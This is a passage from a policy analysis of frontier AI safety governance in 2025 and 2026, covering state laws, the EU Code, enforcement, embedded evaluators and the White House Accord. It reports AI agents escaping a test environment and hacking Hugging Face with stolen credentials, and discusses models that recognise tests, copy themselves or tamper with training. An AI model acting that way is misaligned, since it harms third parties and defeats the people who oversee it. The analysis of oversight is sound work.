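Habryka guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had moved to plans based on conditional commitments. Karnofsky objected that the enthusiasm for testing began before those commitments, that tests are useful for other reasons, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. Beth Barnes of METR said that only two or three of its current employees had left full-time technical safety jobs to join. Another commenter listed fourteen METR staff who had long been in the AI safety community, but Barnes replied that few had held such jobs.

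Habryka then accepted that he had overstated some of his figures, and lowered his estimate of how much of Anthropic's safety work was organised around the RSP from "most" to something like 15% to 20%. But he had never been thinking only of technical researchers. He considered organisers and communicators more valuable, and a campaign aimed at governments would have needed them. Nobody in the exchange counted how many of them had gone to work on company policies, so the claim that talent was diverted rests largely on impressions.

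### Can asking for something create support for it?

Karnofsky mostly treats political will as a condition that advocates have to work within. He points out that RSPs appeared when strict regulation seemed close to its most likely. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had recently begun warning the public about catastrophe, and a British summit and an American executive order soon followed. Anyone who extrapolated from that year would have expected far more regulation by 2026 than there was.

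A commenter replied that companies were partly responsible for the lack of political will they complained about. The commenter argued that more people would support a pause if Amodei told the public it was possible and desirable, but that he had opened several essays by dismissing the idea.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict limits on training would be worth 100 and conditional commitments 10. If advocates have a 2% chance of winning the limits and a 50% chance of winning the commitments, asking for limits is worth 2 on average and asking for commitments is worth 5. If political will is fixed, they should ask for commitments.

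Now suppose that several years of asking for strict limits would raise the chance of winning them to 8%. That request would then be worth 8, and it would be the better choice. With V and v as the values of the limits and the commitments, and p and q as the chances of winning them, advocates should ask for limits when:

p > qv / V

In this example the right-hand side is 5%. The decision depends on whether campaigning can move p across 5%, and nobody can measure a chance that small precisely enough to tell.

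Campaigning could also reduce support if an extreme demand discredits the people who make it. Conditional commitments may change p too. Karnofsky hoped they would raise it by getting people used to the idea that some discoveries justify stopping. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory of self-regulation, voluntary measures lower p because they leave the public with less to gain from a law.

Karnofsky doesn't really believe that political will is fixed. He argued that a company is more credible when it proposes a slowdown while it is ahead. He also thought Anthropic's retreat might help regulators see that they couldn't leave safety to the companies. Both arguments hold only if a company's behaviour can change what governments are willing to do.

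Habryka expected plain speech to work better. In his experience, almost every policymaker who seriously considered the danger concluded that the world had to prevent artificial superintelligence. He may well be right, but policymakers who agree to think hard about human extinction are probably easier to persuade than the rest.

### Polls, votes and September 2026

In 2023, the American public seemed receptive to slowing AI development. That July, YouGov polled voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, and found that 72% preferred to slow it down and 8% preferred to speed it up. A reader of *We're Not Ready* cited surveys of this kind as a reason to campaign for an enforced global pause. Another reader thought the public might support a pause on larger models but not the broader one Karnofsky had described, which the reader said could practically dismantle the chipmaker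 Nvidia, destroy many jobs and hurt the stock market.

The second reader is right that such polls have a weakness, since people can easily tell a pollster that AI should slow down without showing what they would give up for it. Still, the figures suggest that legislators had some public support for slowing AI in 2023 and made little use of it. Perhaps too few people had pressed them to act, as Habryka's view implies, or perhaps they had heard the demand and cared more about other things.

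California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. He objected in part because the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, which is also a standard objection to computing caps. A year later he signed SB 53, a transparency law.

Karnofsky's side can argue that the milder law, SB 53, succeeded because companies were already writing frameworks. Habryka's side can argue that a majority of legislators had voted for a stronger bill, SB 1047, and that only the governor's veto stopped it. The more demanding bill may also have helped SB 53 pass by making it look moderate.

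The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote showed very little support for preventing states from regulating AI, but it was not a vote to limit AI development. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the recommendation included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace those laws.

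Europe went further towards the conditional approach. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is close to what METR wanted regulators to adopt, so Habryka was too quick to declare the idea dead. But the companies still make the initial judgement about what is acceptable, which was one of the critics' worries in 2023.

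Political will then seems to have shifted a long way within a few months. In September 2026 the heads of rival companies endorsed Amodei's proposal to slow down. Congress now has several bills on frontier AI, though it has passed none of them. Hubinger's "extremely unlikely" looks too pessimistic.

The most obvious cause was the hacking by AI agents that summer, not advocacy. Earlier advocacy may still have influenced what people proposed in response. Amodei called for testing and outside evaluators, ideas that developed from the conditional approach, while Sanders wanted an outright ban. In February, Barnes had said that one of METR's purposes was to be ready to direct political will toward a better-informed response if that will ever became much stronger. On that view, the years spent on testing were preparation for a moment like this one. Habryka could answer that the incidents alarmed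 politicians so much because people had been warning them directly about worse to come. Both could be true, and no one can know how Congress would have reacted to the same incidents after three years of hearing mainly about limits on training.

A fairer criticism of advocates is that they learned so little about the alternative. Karnofsky wrote in a 2023 footnote that at least someone should be campaigning for a pause, because the attempt would show how far the public could be mobilised. More than two years later, a participant in the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussion who had campaigned for a treaty complained that there was still no significant funding for raising public awareness. The participant suggested asking projects how many people they reached, surveying those people to measure how many changed their minds, and funding the most effective projects. This would have replaced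 some of the guesswork about p with data, although it would not have shown whether Congress would limit training.

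## What changes when the law makes a company follow its own safety policy?

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state can enforce a company's promises while they are in the framework, but the company decides what to promise and for how long. The law had been in force for nearly eight weeks when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. Dropping the pledge didn't break the law, because the separate, thinner document Anthropic had published to satisfy California contained no binding promise to pause. Even if it had contained one, Anthropic could have removed it, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

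### What each law requires

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the enacted text reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would take about 290 days to perform that many operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

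A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses internally. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

The law covers catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

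Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers. These protections do not cover staff who go to a journalist or an outside testing organisation.

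New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). By then, legislators had brought it much closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation now costs a company at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million. The final act also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

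New York is stricter than California in some ways. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe their practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. The act also creates a developer-funded office that can write further rules and ask companies to publish more, which could prove more useful than the fines.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as using the same template. Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the bill text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and sees unredacted documents, though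 the company can forbid note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls, but is not asked whether the company's framework is strict enough. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, agree to write a framework, follow it, and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They also send the AI Office a report on each model they release. Since August 2026,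 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
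| Size of training run | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ (presumption) |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Non-retaliation listed as a sign of good practice |
| Outside checks | Company describes its own use of them | Company describes its own use of them | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
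| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Why an enforceable policy may promise less

Suppose two companies each release a model after ten days of outside testing. One had promised thirty days in its framework, and the other had promised "appropriate" testing. Under a law like SB 53, only the first company has committed a violation, although both gave the public the same protection. When the first company next revises its framework, its lawyers will probably recommend replacing the thirty-day promise with "appropriate" testing.

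The strength of this temptation depends on the fine. Say that a regulator could prove a breach of the precise promise half the time, but a breach of the vague one only 2% of the time. (These chances are invented.) If F is the fine, vague wording saves the company, on average:

(0.50 − 0.02) × F

With California's maximum fine of $1 million, that is $480,000, which a frontier company would hardly notice. With a fine of $2 billion, it is $960 million. The EU could fine Anthropic roughly $2 billion at most if the company earned revenue for a full year at the rate of its third quarter of 2026. A larger fine therefore gives a company more reason to keep a precise promise but also more reason never to make one, so legislators who want heavy fines have to specify some of what the promise must contain.

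The American laws do this only in part. A company must address all ten subjects, but in California a short description of a weak practice would probably satisfy the law. The European Code is more demanding. Signatories must define "measurable" tiers of risk, include at least one tier that the model has not reached, add a safety margin, and justify why staying within these limits keeps the risk acceptable. If a signatory replaced a number in its threshold with a word like "substantially", as Google DeepMind did in 2025, the AI Office could reasonably ask the company how it planned to measure that.

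SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The ban should cover voluntary policies, blog posts and interviews too, because it isn't limited to the framework. Anthropic can depart from its Responsible Scaling Policy without a penalty under SB 53, but it can't knowingly mislead people about whether it is following the policy. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would protect an honest misjudgement about a model.

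### What companies did with their wording

Anthropic promises less in its legal document than in its voluntary policy, which is the clearest sign that companies treat enforceable promises differently. Separating the documents mainly let Anthropic avoid the possibility that the state would sue it for not following the more ambitious one. Anthropic might instead have wanted to keep the legal document stable, since it has changed the voluntary policy five times in 2026. But if the voluntary policy had also been the legal document, SB 53 would only have required Anthropic to publish its reasons for each material change, which it did anyway.

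Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its voluntary policy is weaker evidence, even though it came soon after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic could already depart from that policy without breaching the framework SB 53 requires, so the law gave it little reason to loosen the policy.

Events at xAI fit both sides of the theory. On 31 July 2025 the company announced it would sign the European Code's safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The following month it published its fuller framework, which weakened its promise to notify law enforcement. Perhaps legal duties pushed xAI to cover more subjects but promise less on some of them. But the framework was already overdue, so the law may have had little to do with it.

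The laws may also have encouraged some disclosure. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of risk assessments for internal models, and the European Code requires a written case for each model's safety. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information. Once a company has to prepare this material for regulators, publishing a version of it takes less extra work, though Anthropic also had its own reasons to publish.

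### Who signed the European Code?

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories, but not the leading Chinese developer DeepSeek. Signatories get a simpler way to demonstrate compliance and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American state laws don't offer companies these rewards for making a promise.

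xAI signed the safety chapter but declined the chapters on transparency and copyright, which would be surprising if companies mainly feared binding safety promises. One possible reason is that the safety chapter lets a company write its own risk criteria, which leaves it more discretion than filling in a standard form about its model or adopting a copyright policy. Musk's long-standing concern about dangerous AI could also explain the choice.

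Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The Act still applies to Meta. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't follow the Code has to show compliance by other means.

Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a company will publish its safety framework either. Mistral signed the whole Code, yet the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a framework in July 2026. Mistral may still be complying, because signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. But without a published framework, outsiders can't check whether Mistral has done what it agreed to do.

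### Does Europe already require acceptable risk?

A reader of the Code might object that much of the argument about voluntary promises is out of date, because Europe already has a binding rule. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they have to add safeguards and reassess the model, and withhold, restrict or recall it where necessary.

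The Code's rule on proceeding is close to the pledge that Anthropic dropped, and Anthropic has signed the Code. Under its new RSP, Anthropic may go ahead with a risky model partly because its rivals' models are just as dangerous. The Code's rule has no exception for careless rivals. Anthropic could argue that a model that adds little to the existing danger poses an acceptable risk, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

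The EU's AI Office is in a much better position to disagree with a company than California's attorney general, who can ask whether the company followed its framework but has little basis for complaining that the framework was too lax. The AI Office receives a report with the company's detailed justification for going ahead, including the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update this report at least every six months. So the objection is right that Europe has gone well beyond transparency.

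But each company still defines acceptable risk for itself, and the Code contains no common limit, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths. The rule will become a standard only if the Commission rejects a company's criteria and the decision survives a challenge in court. If the Commission accepts whatever companies submit, the European rule will work much like the American ones but require more paperwork.

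The Commission also needs people who can argue with a frontier company about its tests. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and much faster hiring. They warned that officials there were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to watch developments at the frontier. They wrote the chapter for roughly 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could cross the computing threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission narrows the rules, its safety staff could spend much of their time on models that are no longer among the most dangerous.

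### Enforcement so far

The best-known accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune, OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging its developers' work. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it, but said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

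No court appears to have ruled on this. The case shows how hard it could be to prove a breach, because a company that writes an ambiguous sentence can also offer the interpretation that suits it best. But under SB 53 OpenAI had to defend its interpretation as a matter of law, whereas before, a critic could only have accused it of inconsistency. That probably made its staff read the document more carefully.

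SB 53 was less useful when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems that summer. The law counts an event as a critical safety incident only if it involves death, injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four break-ins by its models and found no attempt at concealment. On that account, California probably did not require Anthropic to report the kind of event that most alarmed politicians in 2026. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter reporting deadlines wouldn't have helped.

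The public also can't see what companies have reported. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its emergency office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Secrecy may make companies more candid, as it did for nuclear operators, but it prevents customers and journalists from adding pressure.

European enforcement could have greater consequences. The Commission's powers to request information, examine models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both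 companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could do little about a dangerous model until the company was ready to sell it in Europe. Signatories of the Code have agreed to manage risks during development too, but the Commission's power to fine them comes from the Act. An investigation might settle how much of the Code the Commission can enforce before a model is released.

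The widest inquiry in the United States relies on a consumer protection law that is not specific to AI. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

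The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers that it tests its models in a certain way and doesn't, that statement might be deceptive even if the company had no duty to make it. A voluntary policy can therefore create legal risk without any AI statute. The subpoenas are demands for evidence and do not show that either company misled anyone.

The FTC has used the same power to police privacy policies since the late 1990s, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had deceived users about their control of their data. Companies learned that breaking a written privacy promise could be expensive, and many learned to write long policies that reserve broad rights to use people's data. AI companies could easily respond to safety investigations the same way, especially if the FTC punishes those that published detailed promises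 and leaves alone those that said little.

### Have companies changed what they do?

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but complained that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. The law was therefore likely to change more at companies that had been doing little than at Anthropic or OpenAI. Illinois's law will add only modest work for now, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which says developers already complying with the other two laws will need no significant new resources for more than a year.

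A few of the duties involve more than producing documents. SB 53 requires a large developer to run an anonymous channel for safety concerns, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and show the reports to its directors every quarter. An executive who might have ignored a warning now knows that the board will probably see it. This could matter a great deal in a crisis, but outsiders can't tell how often employees use these channels.

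The duty to report on internal use of models may have less effect than it seems. A company must send California a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Its framework must also describe how it assesses such risks, so it can't easily skip the assessment. But it chooses the method and can propose its own schedule, so it could do a brief assessment and send a brief summary.

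The harder test is whether these state laws affect releases, and no company is known to have delayed or withheld a model because of one. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 was its own decision, and none of the three laws would have required it. OpenAI responded to the accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex by promising clearer wording, and the model was already on the market. Lawyers may have stopped a release without the public learning of it, since a company has little reason to announce that it nearly broke the law.

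The laws should at least make it harder to weaken a policy quietly. A large developer that materially changes the safety framework the law requires must now publish a justification, something xAI and Google DeepMind did not clearly do in 2025. A company can still weaken its framework for a poor reason, but employees, journalists and the attorney general can compare the published reason with what the company does next.

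Transparency can do more when outsiders are able to compare companies. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care because factories had to report how much of each toxic chemical they released. SB 53 mostly produces written summaries of tests that each company designs for itself. If two companies both report that they found the risk acceptable, a reader can't tell which one tested more thoroughly.

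The Illinois audits might change more inside companies, because the auditor has to examine who is responsible for safety and whether those people have any power. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers prepare by appointing a senior safety officer, giving a board committee oversight of catastrophic risk, and writing down how staff should escalate an incident. These steps would help close the wide gap between the governance measures in most companies' frameworks and the best existing practice. However, the audits do not begin until 2028, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

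## Would outside evaluators inside the company change its decisions?

In September 2026, without waiting for Illinois, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access close to an employee's. METR's team had started at Anthropic by mid-October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Under the transparency laws, nearly everything outsiders know about a company's testing comes from the company. Embedded evaluators could change that because they can examine the testing directly.

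*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's 12 September pledge on outside evaluators, who would verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how models are trained and how the finished models behave. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and thought no agreement to slow down could be verified without them.

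### Why test a model before it is finished?

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, and cites an incident that OpenAI revealed in July. A swarm of the company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. The problem arose well before the end of development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it.

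Companies also use new models internally, often long before they sell them. A model with aims of its own might start running unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers, or tamper with the training of its successor. An outsider who received only the final version would be too late to prevent either.

Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. A tester who has only the model can't find out whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs, or what staff do when the monitoring flags something. Models can also increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in one may mean little. An evaluator with access to training records and a model's internal workings has a better chance of telling whether the model is behaving well only because it recognises the test.

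### What Anthropic and OpenAI delivered

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR's team had started receiving employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy, and had begun talking to Hugging Face. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It said it would show this material to evaluators and let them publish their evidence and conclusions.

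METR has six people at Anthropic, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

Altman had also promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of AI models). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain what each organization agreed to. Both arrangements are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

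| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk-assessment staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
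| What the company can keep out of a report | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results about models used only internally |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | What access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed |

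At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) likened Goodfire's role to contract work. He welcomed the choice of organisations and the questions they would study, but said the deals did not meet Altman's commitment.

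Transluce agrees with him on that point, writing that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message each other about their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. OpenAI and Transluce plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

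A narrow remit can help. Six people with unrestricted access to a company of thousands could spend months working out where to look, whereas Apollo Research has four specific questions to answer. The bigger drawback of OpenAI's terms is that the public will learn little about the models that made embedding seem necessary. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish what it finds. Its full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least ask management difficult questions.

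Both companies can end these arrangements. OpenAI's have fixed terms, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests. Anthropic has promised that METR's access will continue, but Gyges points out that nothing prevents the company from changing its mind, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

### The first report from inside

METR was already working at Anthropic when Amodei made his pledge. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff did about as much work as two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

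METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was rough, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

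METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

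Anthropic had an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Readers of the public report had no way to know how close the judgment about the threshold was.

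Publishing a second opinion can affect a company's decision even if the evaluator has no authority. In the earlier calculation about thresholds, a company declares that a model has crossed one when the harm it expects from staying silent, pL, is greater than the cost of declaring, D. Suppose that evaluators have published their doubts, and that staying silent would now also cost the company an amount E in credibility. It will then declare when pL + E is greater than D, or:

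p > (D − E) / L

In the earlier invented example, L is 100 and a long pause costs 80. Without evaluators, the company waits until it is 80% sure before declaring. If E is 30, it waits until it is 50% sure, so it still does not declare if the evidence puts the probability at 40%. If declaring costs only 35, because it leads to extra reports and no pause, the same E lowers the threshold from 35% to 5%, and the company declares. Evaluators who can only publish should therefore have the most influence over decisions that cost the company fairly little.

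Anthropic's behaviour in November was at least consistent with this. It said it broadly agreed with METR, activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and paused the release of new advanced models on 30 November. But in September Amodei had already named the acceleration as his main concern, and the hacking incidents had given the company other reasons to be careful. METR's report may have made no difference to either decision. Its effect outside the company is easier to see, since NPR reports that it prompted calls for new regulation of AI that builds better AI.

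E also depends on whether readers trust the evaluator's conclusions, and METR could not show them most of its evidence. Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. The terms it announced in October allow redactions only in certain categories, so the public may learn more from later reports, unless Anthropic interprets those categories broadly.

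The redactions soon caused a dispute with the British Parliament. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about them. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the full report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic would find it harder to refuse this request on the grounds it gave, since a confidential copy should not reach its competitors, although parliamentary committees occasionally leak.

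### Can employees speak freely to evaluators?

Evaluators depend on employees' candour to learn what a company's documents may leave out, such as which warnings managers ignored or which test everyone privately thinks is useless. An incident at OpenAI may have damaged that candour.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

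The three gave a different account in public posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. According to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

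OpenAI denied this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders can't judge who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who give away its secrets, and inviting METR in did not entitle every employee to tell METR everything.

Whoever is right, though, a colleague who can't tell what the three did wrong has a good reason to say as little as possible to the next evaluator. The researchers feared that the company's statements about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

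The agreements that OpenAI signed five weeks later have clearer but strict rules. Apollo Research's evaluators can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive, so a worried employee who hasn't been approved can't confide in them without the company finding out.

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. This keeps gossip out of the reports, and Apollo Research can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But OpenAI still controls the easiest way to prove an embarrassing claim. California's whistleblower protections wouldn't help much, because they don't cover staff who take their concerns to an outside evaluator.

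### The White House Accord

The idea of outside checks spread beyond Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 September, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It gave no dates, but in early December the signatories agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates.

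| Layer | Purpose | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do during training and use, and stop them hacking into other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
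| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the other three and receive their reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although both had joined the White House commitments of 2023.

The Accord creates no regulatory requirements and sets no penalties. It acknowledges that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Companies still had an obvious reason to sign, because a signature at the White House was an easy way to respond to public concern. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety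 pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The deadlines make the Accord a better promise than it was in September, because people can now see when a company misses one. If Meta has not named an auditor by New Year's Day, journalists will ask why. But the Accord still requires little. The companies write their own minimum standards, and the Accord sets no date for auditors to finish and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls were working as designed even if the design was poor.

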